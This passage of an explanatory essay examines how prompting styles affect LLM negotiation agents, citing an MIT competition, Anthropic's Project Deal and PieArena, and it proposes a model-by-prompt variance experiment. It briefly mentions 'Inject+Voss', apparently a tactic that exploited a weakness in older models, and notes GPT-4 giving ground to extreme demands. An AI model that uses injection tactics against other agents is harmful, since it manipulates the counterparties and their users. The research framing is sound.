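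Friendliness between colleagues is a less convincing explanation. Anthropic says it didn't make the marketplace especially competitive, and people who share an office may hesitate to ask for ruthless tactics, which would make their prompts more alike. But accommodating opponents should make an aggressive agent more successful, as they did when GPT-4 kept splitting the difference with whoever made extreme demands.

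Newer models could change the effect of warm prompts more than the effect of aggressive ones. Warm prompts did well at MIT mainly because they prevented impasses, and about a third of the chair negotiations failed. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, so a warmer prompt could have saved very few deals. In Project Deal's real market, about two-thirds of the listed items went unsold, but many may have had no interested buyers, so it is harder to tell whether warmer prompts could have helped.

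An experiment that crossed many prompts with many models would measure all of this directly:

variance of outcomes = model + prompt + (model × prompt) + everything else

The third term is the part of a prompt's effect that changes from one model to another. It may well be large, since the planning modules tested in PieArena helped Grok-3 far more than GPT-5, and Inject+Voss depended on a weakness that newer models have largely lost. The 197 prompts from the MIT final would be a natural place to start measuring it, since they are already ranked on one model. Running them on several current models would show whether the same prompts still win.
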